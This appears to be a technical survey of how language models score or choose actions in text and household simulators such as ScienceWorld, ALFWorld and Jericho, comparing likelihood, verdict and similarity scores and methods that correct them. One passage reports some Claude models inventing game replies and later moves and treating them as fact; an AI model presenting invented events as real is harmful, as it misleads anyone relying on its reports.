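| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model was by far the most biased, but the bias doesn't shrink steadily with size. Worked examples sometimes increased it, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the examples' correct answers, which may not be spread evenly over the letters. This matters for few-shot action scoring, where a prompt might contain only one or two solved steps.

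Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap for most models, and models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected. But scoring every letter takes the least compute when the probabilities are read before the model reasons, and that is when the bias tends to be largest.

Li and colleagues didn't test lists of hundreds of options. In their closest test, the model had to find the one useful document among 20, and the gap in English was 2 to 7 points. When there are only two options, a scorer can present them in both orders and average the results, as Wang and colleagues did with pairs of chatbot answers.

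### Asking whether an action is correct

A verdict scorer gives the model the goal, the history and one proposed action, and prompts it for a yes or no on whether the action is correct. A yes or no can't rank actions that get the same answer, so the scorer has to convert it into a finer-grained score.

One way to score an action is to ask a model for a verdict several times. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), a household agent proposes 16 actions at each step. A second model, the verifier, reasons about each action and then answers yes or no to whether it is correct. It does this five times per action, and the action's score is the fraction of yes answers. The agent carries out the action with the highest score. This worked only after Singhi and colleagues trained the verifier; an off-the-shelf verifier brought no improvement.

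Five verdicts allow only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so some of the 16 proposals will always tie. The procedure makes 96 model calls per step. Most of them can run in parallel, so a step takes 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single call. Judging all 2,000 ScienceWorld commands this way would take 10,000 calls per step.

The other way is to ask once and read the probability of the answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

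P(yes) = (total probability of the "yes" tokens) / (total probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens)

The score uses totals because a model may have several tokens for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "YES". The score varies continuously, so ties are rare.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) compared this probability, P(yes), with a confidence from 0 to 100 that the model wrote out, using the same model and prompt content for both. Qwen3-32B judged actions, such as function calls, that other AI agents had proposed. The paper measured each score by the chance that it ranks a correct action above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. P(yes) did better than the written confidence on five of six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18.

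The exception was a dataset of calls with missing parameters, where the two scored almost the same. Verdicts were also poor at spotting wrong details within a call. On one set of function calls, P(yes) scored about 0.55 for two of the agents, which is close to guessing. A likelihood score with Holtzman and colleagues' correction, which discounts text that is probable in any context, reached 0.72 to 0.79 on the same set. A text command such as "pick up metal fork" also consists of an action and its details, so a verdict might miss a wrong object that a likelihood score would catch.

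Asking whether a command is correct has another weakness. Several commands can be correct at the same moment, and if the model answers yes to all of them, the best one won't necessarily score highest. Choosing asks the model to compare commands directly, and rating asks it to compare them through the scale.

### Which scores need token probabilities

Each method needs a different kind of access to the model:

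| Score | What the scorer has to read |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of a whole command | Probabilities of tokens that the scorer supplies |
| Expected rating, probability of a letter, P(yes) | Probabilities of a few possible tokens at the point where the model answers |
| Written rating, chosen letter, average of several verdicts | Text only |
| Cosine similarity | Vectors from an embedding model, which can be a separate model |

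With an open-weight model, the probabilities of all tokens are available. *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. That is usually enough to score a yes or no answer, but many commands would contain a token outside the top 20. Zhao and colleagues write that the chat services behind the leading agents don't provide probabilities at all.

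In the job-candidate study, Wang and colleagues could not compute an expected rating for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, because its interface neither restricts the answer to the grade tokens nor returns their probabilities, so they took its ratings from freely written answers. It ranked candidates slightly worse than GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model whose probabilities they could read. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the interface, which is plausible, but they could not test it without GPT-5.4's probabilities.

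Counting repeated answers is a poor way to score actions when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Zhao and colleagues sampled two sizes of a closed commercial model five times on each input, and 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. Agreement among the samples predicted whether a call was correct only a little better than chance, at 0.57 to 0.62.

An alternative is to run a small open-weight model alongside the agent. This model reads the same context and the proposed action, and the score comes from its own probabilities. A scorer twice the size gave no better likelihood scores, but a larger scorer did give better verdicts, so verdicts are a stronger reason to use a larger model with readable probabilities.

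## Where off-the-shelf models fail in simulated environments

A model can rank the wrong command first because the simulator has a rule that nobody could guess, or because the model overlooks everyday knowledge. Golchha and colleagues blamed ScienceWorld's peculiarities for their need to finetune, but that explanation works only if unguessable rules cause a good share of the mistakes. Researchers have counted the everyday oversights fairly carefully, while the evidence on unguessable rules consists mostly of single cases and warnings that people write into prompts.

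### Commands with no everyday counterpart

Most of ScienceWorld's 25 action types do what their names suggest. For example, "open" opens a container and "read" reads a note. In ordinary English, "focus on" a fork would mean to look at it closely, but in ScienceWorld an agent uses the command to declare its intent or its answer. Wang and colleagues, who built the simulator, wanted agents to complete tasks on purpose, so an agent that has to boil water must first focus on the water it intends to boil. In other tasks, the command submits the answer. An agent that has measured a melting point, for example, focuses on one of two boxes to report whether the melting point is above or below a given temperature.

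In ScienceWorld, focusing on the wrong object fails the whole task at once, with a score of −100, according to the prompt in *MemCompiler* (2026). *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes focusing in its prompt as a one-time, irreversible commitment that usually ends the episode if made too early. Nothing leads an off-the-shelf scorer to score "focus on metal pot" very differently from "look at metal pot", even though the first can end the episode.

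Even people who write prompts for ScienceWorld describe the focus command differently. *MemCompiler* tells the agent to focus as many times as the word appears in the task description, which contradicts the idea that focusing is a one-time commitment. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks supports *MemCompiler*, since it has the agent focus on each life stage of a plant or animal, from earliest to latest.

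*ReSkill* (2026) lists a rule for agents that test whether an object conducts electricity. After focusing on the object, the agent should move it to a box and "never focus again". The rule gives a second "focus on metal fork" as an example of what to avoid, because the agent would be observing instead of acting. An agent that needs this rule is using "focus" in its ordinary English sense.

Finetuning doesn't always fix the problem. Golchha and colleagues list the commands that their finetuned ranker selected for one task about changing a substance's state. The list includes "focus on metal pot" but not "focus on soap in kitchen", which the recorded solution used.

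In ScienceWorld, an agent can let time pass with "wait", which skips ten steps, or "wait1", which skips one. Heating and cooling take many steps, so the agent has to wait repeatedly, but if it skips ten steps at a time, it can miss the temperature at which a substance melts. Waiting too long can also ruin the task, because a substance that gets hot enough burns to ash and a plant without water dies.

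The commands for building circuits are even more unusual. Wang and colleagues gave every non-electrical object two virtual terminals, so that an agent can wire a fork into a circuit. The resulting command, "connect metal fork terminal 1 to cathode in red light bulb", contains a phrase that hardly anyone has ever written, so a likelihood scorer will give it a lower score.

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliar commands lower a model's score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played cooking games in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. It scored 18% with a generic prompt that explained nothing about the games, between 28% and 32% with prompts that included the command templates, and 39% with a prompt that listed the valid actions at every step. The prompts came from four other projects and differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose.

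### Physics that differs from the real world

In ALFRED, an object counts as clean once it has been in a sink with the tap running. Soap, scrubbing and drying aren't needed, although the rooms contain soap bottles and sponges. A scorer that relies on how people describe washing up might send the agent to fetch a sponge. The agent can carry only one object, so it would then waste more steps putting the sponge down.

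Each cutting board in Overcooked holds one item. Tan and colleagues point out that a language model may keep trying to put lettuce on a board that already has a tomato on it, which would be sensible in a real kitchen. They add that a model may try to put cucumber and pepper in a salad when the game has neither. Scoring a fixed list of commands prevents the second mistake, since no command mentions those ingredients, but it doesn't prevent the first if the list includes the occupied board.

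Neither example includes a count, but *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well general knowledge predicts a simulator's behaviour in ALFWorld. The experiment used an agent with four billion weights that had already had some reinforcement learning in ALFWorld. At each step, the agent proposed four commands. A separate world model predicted the game's reply to each command, and a third model, the critic, estimated the chance of success from each predicted situation. The agent then carried out the command with the highest estimated chance of success.

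The agent completed 56.9% of 274 games when it took the command it had proposed most often. It completed 61.7% with an off-the-shelf world model, 66.4% after the world model was trained on ALFWorld, and 70.4% when the critic received the game's real replies. The off-the-shelf model therefore provided 4.8 of the 13.5 points available from knowing what each command would do, and training added another 4.7. These results suggest that an untrained model's knowledge of household physics is useful but incomplete, though the differences are small (4.8 points is 13 games) and the critic had learned from ALFWorld in every condition.

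### Preconditions and hidden contents

Many actions work only if others have come before them. The Embodied Agent Interface website gives the example of soaking a rag, which requires the agent to hold the rag, stand next to the sink and have the tap running.

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind that website, has the best count of such mistakes. It tested 18 language models on two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Chores take an average of 8.8 steps in VirtualHome and 14.6 in BEHAVIOR. In one test, the model receives the starting state, the goal and a description of what each action requires and changes, then writes the entire plan. A program runs the plan and classifies any error that stops it.

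The table gives percentages of plans for four of the models. It leaves out formatting mistakes, and also unneeded steps.

| Model and simulator | Ran to the end | Missing step | Wrong order | Unsuitable object | Invented object or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, VirtualHome | 66.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, BEHAVIOR | 42.0 | 38.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o, VirtualHome | 81.3 | 15.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
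| GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | 53.0 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, VirtualHome | 81.3 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BEHAVIOR | 69.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| o1-preview, VirtualHome | 72.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 11.5 |
| o1-preview, BEHAVIOR | 91.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Missing steps are the most common failure in seven of the eight rows. On BEHAVIOR they account for 36 of GPT-4o's 47 failures per 100 plans. Li and colleagues report an overall rate of 45.2% for errors of this general kind, with missing steps at 19.5% and unneeded steps, such as opening a box twice, at 14.2%.

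The missing steps are usually ordinary ones. Models had characters start chores without first getting up from sitting or lying down, or take things out of closed containers without opening them. Li and colleagues attribute part of this to reporting bias, because people leave obvious steps out of what they write and models trained on that writing leave them out too. Asked to turn "serve a meal" into a precise goal, every model put the chicken on the table, though the simulator required it to be on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and assume the plate.

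This doesn't fit well with Golchha and colleagues' explanation, because the models failed on things that general knowledge predicts. Closed containers aren't specific to one simulator, and the models had a description of what each action required.

A list of valid actions makes an action scorer's task easier because it rules out impossible actions, such as taking milk out of a closed fridge. But the scorer still has to rank "open fridge" highly when nothing on the list mentions milk. In ScienceWorld, objects in a closed container stay invisible until the agent opens it. A scorer that ranks commands by their similarity to the goal is at a disadvantage here, since the right command may share no word with the goal. The same problem occurs in ALFWorld when the agent's hands are full, because the best command may be to put down an object that has nothing to do with the next step.

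General knowledge isn't enough to determine what is in a particular cupboard. After Gao and colleagues trained their world model on 48,000 steps of ALFWorld, it predicted 99.7% of the game's replies word for word when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but got only 26% right when they revealed new objects. Seeing these objects also helped the agent choose actions. When Gao and colleagues deleted newly revealed objects from the game's real replies, the agent's success rate fell from 70.4% to 59.1%.

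ScienceWorld tasks can include hidden faults as well as hidden objects. In some versions the stove is disabled, and the agent has to find another source of heat, such as the blast furnace in the foundry. An agent that knows how to boil water will correctly rank "activate stove" first. The score for that action should drop after the stove has failed, but whether it does depends on the history in the prompt.

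### A relevant action at the wrong step

Gao and colleagues describe an ALFWorld agent that has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet, but finds the plate, picks it up and puts it away without cleaning it. Every command it chose belongs to the task. Putting the plate away is the correct last step and matches the wording of the goal almost exactly, so both a likelihood score and a similarity score will probably favour it as soon as the agent picks up the plate.

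The simulator's replies don't help much, because the amount of new text is a poor guide to progress. Gao and colleagues observe that opening a cabinet can produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces a short but essential confirmation.

In their experiment with four proposed commands, the agent's success rose by 13.5 points when the critic judged each command after seeing its real consequences, even though the proposals came from the same agent. Only 2.6 of those points came from spotting a command that would finish the task immediately. The rest came from choosing better intermediate steps.

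In ScienceWorld, timing errors often involve the special commands. An agent might choose the right plant but focus on the adult before the seed. It might also put the fork in the blue box before wiring the circuit, which skips the experiment even if the fork conducts.

Golchha and colleagues' ranker can't learn any of this because it reads only the task description, not the current state. They limited its input to avoid overfitting and left the timing of actions to the second agent, which does see the state. Any improvement from finetuning the ranker therefore didn't come from better timing.

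### Long lists of near-identical commands

Combining ScienceWorld's action types with its roughly 200 objects gives about 200,000 possible commands. Removing the invalid ones leaves around 2,000, but many of these are hard to tell apart.

Circuit tasks show how the list of possible actions grows. In Wang and colleagues' example, a workshop contains nine electrical components, and the agent brings a fork. Each of the ten objects has two terminals, so there are 180 ways to join two terminals on different objects, or 360 if the list includes both word orders. Nearly all of these commands involve batteries, wires or bulbs, so they look relevant to a task about electricity.

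The candidate actions can also be hard to tell apart. "Connect battery cathode to orange wire terminal 1" and the same command with "terminal 2" differ only in the last digit. Either works for the first connection, because a wire works in both directions. The next connection has to use the end that is still free, and the agent can only tell which end that is from the history. A likelihood scorer has to distinguish the two commands by the probability of a single token.

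Valid commands can also be pointless. Golchha and colleagues' ranker, for example, kept "pour metal pot into metal pot" from the list it chose from. A filter that passes 50 commands can tolerate a few of these, but an agent that carries out the top-ranked command can't. The more near-duplicates there are, the more often small scoring errors will decide which command comes first.

### Untrained scorers against trained systems

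In *SwiftSage*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) built a ScienceWorld agent modeled on SayCan. ScienceWorld provides no estimate of what a robot can do, so they used a similarity measure instead. GPT-4 read one or two complete solutions to other versions of the same task and wrote its five best guesses at the next command. Sentence-BERT, an off-the-shelf embedding model, then ranked every valid action by its similarity to those guesses. This is few-shot scoring because GPT-4 was given worked solutions.

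The agent averaged 33.8 points out of 100 over the 30 tasks. It scored 43.8 on short tasks, 36.6 on medium ones and 23.7 on long ones. The scores for single tasks vary enormously:

| Task | SayCan-style ranker | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Find the longest-lived animal | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Test whether a named object conducts electricity | 99.6 | 76.2 |
| Test whether an unknown substance conducts electricity | 47.8 | 88.8 |
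| Boil a substance | 33.1 | 3.5 |
| Freeze a substance | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Change a substance's state in any way | 0.4 | 9.9 |

The ranker did well on the animal task, even though the task depends on "focus on", the most peculiar command in ScienceWorld. The worked solutions in the prompt had shown GPT-4 how to use the command, so a strange command need not remain an obstacle if the model sees it used once. The same kind of worked solution didn't help much with changing a substance's state, which requires a long sequence of finding, heating or cooling, and waiting.

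The ranker scored half as high on the conductivity task with an unknown substance as on the one with familiar objects. General knowledge is enough to tell that a metal fork conducts, but the agent has to run an experiment to find out whether "unknown substance B" does. The drop may be due as much to chance or to the ranker's method as to missing knowledge, because ReAct, a method in which GPT-4 writes out its thoughts between actions, scored higher on the unknown substance.

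ReAct averaged 36.4 overall. Lin and colleagues matched its commands to valid actions much more crudely, by picking the action with the fewest differing characters. This worked about as well as Sentence-BERT, which suggests that GPT-4's choice of what to do limited both agents more than the final ranking did. The comparison isn't clean, though, because ReAct also had extra reasoning steps.

Finetuning made a large difference at the time. A finetuned model with 770 million weights scored 49.2 by itself, well above GPT-4 with either method. SwiftSage, which combines that model with GPT-4 as a planner, scored 84.7. Part of the improvement came from better GPT-4 prompts, which included a short explanation of each type of action.

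Szot and colleagues made a similar comparison for their household robot. Their system, LLaRP, combines a frozen language model with parts trained on reward. They tested it on 1,000 instructions that were not used in training. Some reworded a task from training, for instance by asking for "the round red fruit". Others required new behaviour, such as putting an apple in the fridge only if the fridge was open. LLaRP completed 42% of the instructions, and zero-shot language models completed 22%.

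An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, learned from the same simulator without a pretrained language model and succeeded on 25% of the instructions. The off-the-shelf language model did about as badly. LLaRP, which combined pretraining with training in the simulator, did nearly twice as well as either but still failed on more than half of the instructions. LLaRP also had to learn to use camera images, so its 20-point lead over the off-the-shelf model doesn't measure the effect of learning the simulator's rules alone.

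### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

These comparisons use models from 2023, and off-the-shelf models have improved a lot since then. Cui and colleagues provide the most consistent record, since they test every model the same way. Their suite of 122 games, first published in 2025 and since run on models from late 2026, includes 30 ScienceWorld tasks, 12 ALFWorld tasks and 54 Jericho games. They prompt the model to aim for the highest score, answer with one short command and try "help" when stuck. The prompt contains no list of valid actions, no rules and no worked examples. The model writes its own commands for up to 100 steps.

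The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the models, with the small open models at the bottom.

| Model | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.3 | 75.0 | 9.6 |
| o3 (medium) | 93.0 | 88.3 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 22.8 |
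| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.5 | 70.0 | 6.2 |

On ScienceWorld, the ten best models score between 90 and 96. In 2022, the best agent that Wang and colleagues trained on the simulator averaged 17, and in 2023 GPT-4 averaged between 34 and 45 when given worked solutions. Strong models without training or examples now outscore SwiftSage, which used both. On ALFWorld, most of the top ten models complete every game.

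The ScienceWorld scores aren't strictly comparable over time. In Cui and colleagues' version, the agent can restart the game whenever it likes, and its score is the highest it reached. An agent that focuses on the wrong object can find out what the command does, restart and get it right. Success after a restart shows that the model can learn an idiosyncrasy during play, but not that it ranked the command correctly beforehand. The parser also accepts phrases close to the official command.

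Jericho remains much harder, though unfamiliar commands are no longer the main reason. In an analysis of strong models from 2025 and early 2026, the games rejected 9.7% of the commands from models that answered directly and 6.9% from those that reasoned first. In most runs, the agent used up its 100 steps, often by revisiting places and repeating failed actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 24.9 at 100 steps. It reaches 66.9 with 500 steps, while following a published walkthrough reaches 95.8.

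Some of that progress comes from memory. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary on the first step of *Zork* included "I know the classic walkthrough". They think the newest models differ from older ones more in how well they return to the plan after something unexpected than in what they remember. Memory may also raise scores on ScienceWorld, because Wang and colleagues released solutions to every task along with the simulator. It is hard to guarantee that a model trained on much of the internet was not trained on the environment.

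In Li and colleagues' tests of household planning, reasoning helped with steps that common sense can supply, but it didn't help the model keep to objects and actions the simulator recognizes. The reasoning model o1-preview left out a necessary step in 6% of BEHAVIOR plans, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. In VirtualHome, however, it invented objects or actions in 11.5% of plans, compared with 2% for GPT-4o.

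An agent that writes its own commands can also make up game events, which a model that only ranks a list of commands can't do because it produces no text. When several recent Claude models answered in plain text, they often continued past the first command, inventing the game's reply, their own next move and sometimes the ending, and then treated all of it as fact. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of 1,100 responses from Claude Opus 4.8, and in matched Jericho games its average score fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. They now have these models submit each command through a tool.

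All of these recent scores come from agents that reason and write commands. The results for off-the-shelf models that rank a list are older or come from smaller models: GPT-4 with Sentence-BERT, the 22% on Szot and colleagues' household tasks, and the verifier that gave Singhi and colleagues no improvement. The strongest models are also hard to test as likelihood scorers because some services withhold token probabilities.

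Scorers therefore tend to use smaller open models, which have improved much less. Qwen3.5-4B completed no ALFWorld games in Cui and colleagues' tests, whereas Gao and colleagues' agents, which also have four billion weights, completed between 63.5% and 87.5% after reinforcement learning. These agents had a list of valid actions and only 40 steps, while Qwen3.5-4B had 100 steps but no list. A list would probably have helped Qwen3.5-4B, as it helped Qwen3-8B in the cooking games, but neither study shows by how much.

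## Correcting scores without changing the model

Without training an off-the-shelf model, researchers can correct some of its mistakes by combining its scores with outside information, such as an estimate of which actions will work or a record of which actions led to good results before. Most of this information comes from the environment, so the performance of these systems doesn't depend only on the model's general knowledge. Each correction suits a particular kind of mistake, and only some help when the mistake comes from a rule that nobody could guess.

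### Multiplying by the chance of success

A language model can give a high probability to an action that the agent can't carry out at the moment. SayCan, the robot system that Carta and colleagues credit with the likelihood method, corrects for this. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a one-armed kitchen robot a set of short skills, each with a text description such as "pick up the sponge". For an instruction *i* and a current state *s*, the score of the skill with description *a* is

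score(*a*) = P(*a* | *i*) × P(success | *s*, *a*)

Here P(*a* | *i*) is the likelihood score from a frozen language model, PaLM, and P(success | *s*, *a*) is the estimated chance that the robot would complete the skill if it tried now. Multiplying them assumes that a failed skill brings the robot no closer to finishing the task.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in sight. With invented numbers, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The language score alone would make the robot reach for a sponge that isn't there. If picking up has a 0.1 chance of success and finding has 0.9, multiplying each probability by its chance of success gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt and scores every skill again, repeating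 until "done" scores highest.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a practice kitchen and a real one. Three people judged each plan and each performance, and two of them had to approve. The prompt contained worked examples, so the language score was few-shot.

| Method | Correct plans | Instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, practice kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
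| Language score alone | 67% | not reported |
| Free text matched to the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |

Ahn and colleagues write that grounding the language model in this way nearly doubles performance. It halves planning errors, from 33% to 16%. The table gives no execution rate for the language score alone, so it's unclear how many more tasks the robot finished because of the estimate.

The improvement was largest where the right action depended on the robot's situation. For 11 instructions, such as putting a can of coke on the counter, the task began at different stages of completion. SayCan planned 7 of them correctly, compared with 2 using the language score alone. On 15 instructions that spelled out the task, each method planned 14 correctly.

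The language model caused 65% of SayCan's remaining errors, and the feasibility estimate caused the other 35%. On long tasks, the language model often chose "done" too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The feasibility estimate can't catch this mistake, because the robot can always stop. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 70%.

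The language model wasn't trained for the kitchen, but the rest of the system was. Ahn and colleagues trained the estimate by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the kitchen, with a reward of 1 when the robot completed a skill and 0 when it didn't. Training took about 100 hours on 16 specialised chips, plus 6,000 processes that collected attempts and computed training targets. The robot learned its movements separately, partly from 68,000 demonstrations that people had recorded over 11 months by steering robots remotely. Some estimates were much simpler. For placing an object, the program checked the state of the gripper, and a tabletop version that Ahn and colleagues released uses an object detector.

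ScienceWorld's list of valid actions is already a perfect feasibility estimate, with a 1 for every command on the list and a 0 for everything else, so multiplying by it again would change nothing. The simulator accepts "focus on metal pot" whenever the pot is in view, even if the command then fails the whole task. A feasibility estimate therefore corrects mistakes about what an agent can do, but not about what a command means.

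An estimate of each action's chance of success helps more when a fixed list includes impossible actions, though it may have to be very close to zero for those actions to outweigh the language score. In Tan and colleagues' second kitchen, "serve the dish" had a raw share of 49% when there was no dish to serve, and the correct command, about the cutting board, had 0.11%. If these shares were multiplied by estimated chances of success of 1% for serving and 90% for the correct command, serving would still score about five times higher.

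Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, measured how well a frozen model chooses actions when every option is possible. They built a household environment from VirtualHome, with about 450 objects, and had GPT-4o mini choose each action from those applicable in the current state. Because the list was long, the program split it into groups of 100. The model picked one action from each group and then chose among those picks.

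Every plan ran without an error, but the model completed only 41% of attempts at ten household tasks. When it first wrote a rough plan and kept that plan in the prompt as a guide, it completed 69%, again without trying any impossible action. It had no information about the home when it wrote the guide, so the improvement came from planning ahead and not from new facts. ProgPrompt, an earlier system in which a language model writes its plan as program code, reached 47% on the same tasks.

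### Adding the objects in the room

When a simulator supplies no list of valid actions, the scorer has to find out which objects are present. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues' mapping method replaces each step a model writes with the closest step VirtualHome allows, without checking which objects are in the home. It can therefore produce a step about an object that isn't there, and it can't tell two plates apart.

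Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, extended the mapping method with a score made of five parts:

*s* = *w*₁*L* + *w*₂*M* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*N* + *w*₅*D*

*L* is the probability the language model gives to the step it wrote, and *M* is the similarity between that step and the closest allowed one. *N* measures how closely the object's name matches the name of something in the home. *R* measures how strongly the language model associates the object with those already in the plan, using sentences of the form "cup and table are related". *D* is exp(−*d*/100), where *d* is the object's distance from the objects the agent used last, so a plate at a distance of 20 gets 0.82 and one at 200 gets 0.14. The program also subtracts a penalty when a plan repeats the same action on the same object, which encourages an agent setting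 a table to pick up a different plate.

Gramopadhye and Szafir used 25 VirtualHome tasks to choose the weights *w*₁ to *w*₅, so the scoring formula is fitted to that simulator even though the language model stays frozen.

The formula does not include objects' states, such as open or closed. These states affect only the worked example in the prompt, which the program takes from a similar task in a similar home. The score therefore cannot directly favour opening a fridge before taking out the milk.

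With GPT-2 as the planner, Gramopadhye and Szafir report improvements of 310% in executability and 147% in correctness. Those percentages are the new scores divided by the old ones:

| Measure | Mapping method | With scene information | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 16.4% | 50.8% | 210% |
| Correctness | 33.3% | 49.0% | 47% |

Executability is the share of a plan's steps that ran before one failed. With scene information, about half of the steps still didn't run.

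Correctness compares the changes a plan made in the home with those made by a plan a person wrote. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 33%, the same as the starting level, although its plans averaged one step and only 9% of its steps ran. A plan that does almost nothing apparently scores about that much, so the mapping method may have achieved very little with this planner.

Gramopadhye and Szafir got most of the improvement from the two parts that compare object names, *N* and *R*, which together raised executability to 43.9% without the other parts. Distance helped mainly with repeated objects. In 23 plans that repeated the same step on the same object, adding the distance score and the repetition penalty raised executability from 42.6% to 58.6% and cut the average plan from 19 steps to 9.

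The largest planner, GPT-2 XL, reached 32% executability, against 50% for the next size down. It tended to write complicated steps, such as getting a shampoo bottle and entering the shower, that matched no single allowed action. Scene information doesn't fix this, because the model puts too much into one step. That information would also add little in ScienceWorld, where the valid commands already name only objects the agent can reach.

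### Previewing the outcome

An action can be possible and relevant but still wrong at this point in the task. One way to catch this is to preview each action's outcome, either by trying the action in the simulator and undoing it or by having a model predict the result.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, used the simulator itself. Their agent plays nine Jericho games with the list of valid actions. Before each move, a method called Monte Carlo tree search plays the game forward many times from the current position and builds a tree of the situations it reaches. At each position in the tree, the search tries the command with the highest value of

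*Q*(*a*) + *C* × P(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average number of points earned so far after command *a*, with later points counting for less, and P(*a*) is the probability GPT-3.5 gives *a*. *N* is the number of visits to this position, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried *a* there, and the constant *C* sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, it plays random commands from there and uses the points they earn to update the averages for the commands that led to it.

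Suppose *C* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A command with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried 39 times gets a bonus of 0.4 × 10 / 40 = 0.1. An untried command with a probability of 0.04 gets 0.04 × 10 / 1 = 0.4, so the search will try it next if the two commands' averages are equal. The language model's probabilities determine which commands the search explores early, and they matter less as results come in. When the search ends, the agent takes the command with the highest *Q*, without using P(*a*).

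The program also keeps the language model's scores from ruling out any command. It reads the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely answers, assigns every other command a log-probability of −10, and divides all of these values by 5 before the softmax. A command with an original probability near 1 is then only about seven times as likely as one outside the top 20.

The table gives average scores on some of the games. The trained search agent, MC-LAVE-RL, uses no large language model. It alternates between searching and training a network on the search results.

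| Game | GPT-3.5 alone | Trained search agent | GPT-3.5 inside a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 0 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deephome | 1 | 35.0 | 67.0 |
| Detective | 30 | 330.0 | 346.7 |
| Ludicorp | 4 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| Temple | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In Zork I, opening a trapdoor earns points immediately, but the agent dies in the dark below unless it took a lantern first, and taking the lantern earns nothing. Search alone gave opening the trapdoor an average of 13.0 and taking the lantern 12.7, so the agent opened the trapdoor. Shi and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write a short lesson after each failed playthrough and add it to later prompts. With lessons about needing a light, the search tried the lantern far more often, and the averages became 4.4 for the trapdoor and 14.3 for the lantern. Across the whole game, removing the lessons lowered the score from 48.7 to 38.3.

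This kind of preview can reveal any peculiarity of the simulator, because the replies come from the simulator itself. But it takes many trials. To choose one of the seven commands in the Zork position, the search tried them 350 times in total. It also needs a game that it can restart from a saved position. A household robot can't use this method to decide whether to drop a plate, because it can't undo the drop.

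A world model avoids this by predicting the replies. Huang and colleagues, in *Beyond State Consistency*, tested these predictions in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the page each would lead to, and the agent chose one of the actions. This took seven model calls per step. On 200 tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's from 19.0% to 26.5%.

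Neither agent received any training, but the world model had learned from the store's own pages. Huang and colleagues started from a world model that others had finetuned on recorded WebShop sessions. They trained it further so that a frozen language model would assign the recorded next action about the same probability after the predicted page as after the real one. This extra training contributed little to planning. The original world model had already brought the two agents to 24.0% and 26.0%, so the improvement was three tasks for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o.

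A world model can also predict that a command will succeed when it would fail in the real environment. In TextWorld, the text-adventure generator, Qwen3-32B solved all 200 games when the original world model simulated them. When Huang and colleagues replayed the same commands in the real games, only 49% succeeded. The agent solved 97% when it played the real games directly, so the gap came from the world model's predictions. If a predicted reply leaves out a constraint, the agent may choose a command that the real game blocks.

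An off-the-shelf world model has the same gaps as an off-the-shelf scorer. If it predicts that focusing on a pot in ScienceWorld only gives a closer look, its preview will make a command that fails the task look harmless. In Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, an off-the-shelf world model provided about a third of the improvement that came from seeing the game's real replies.

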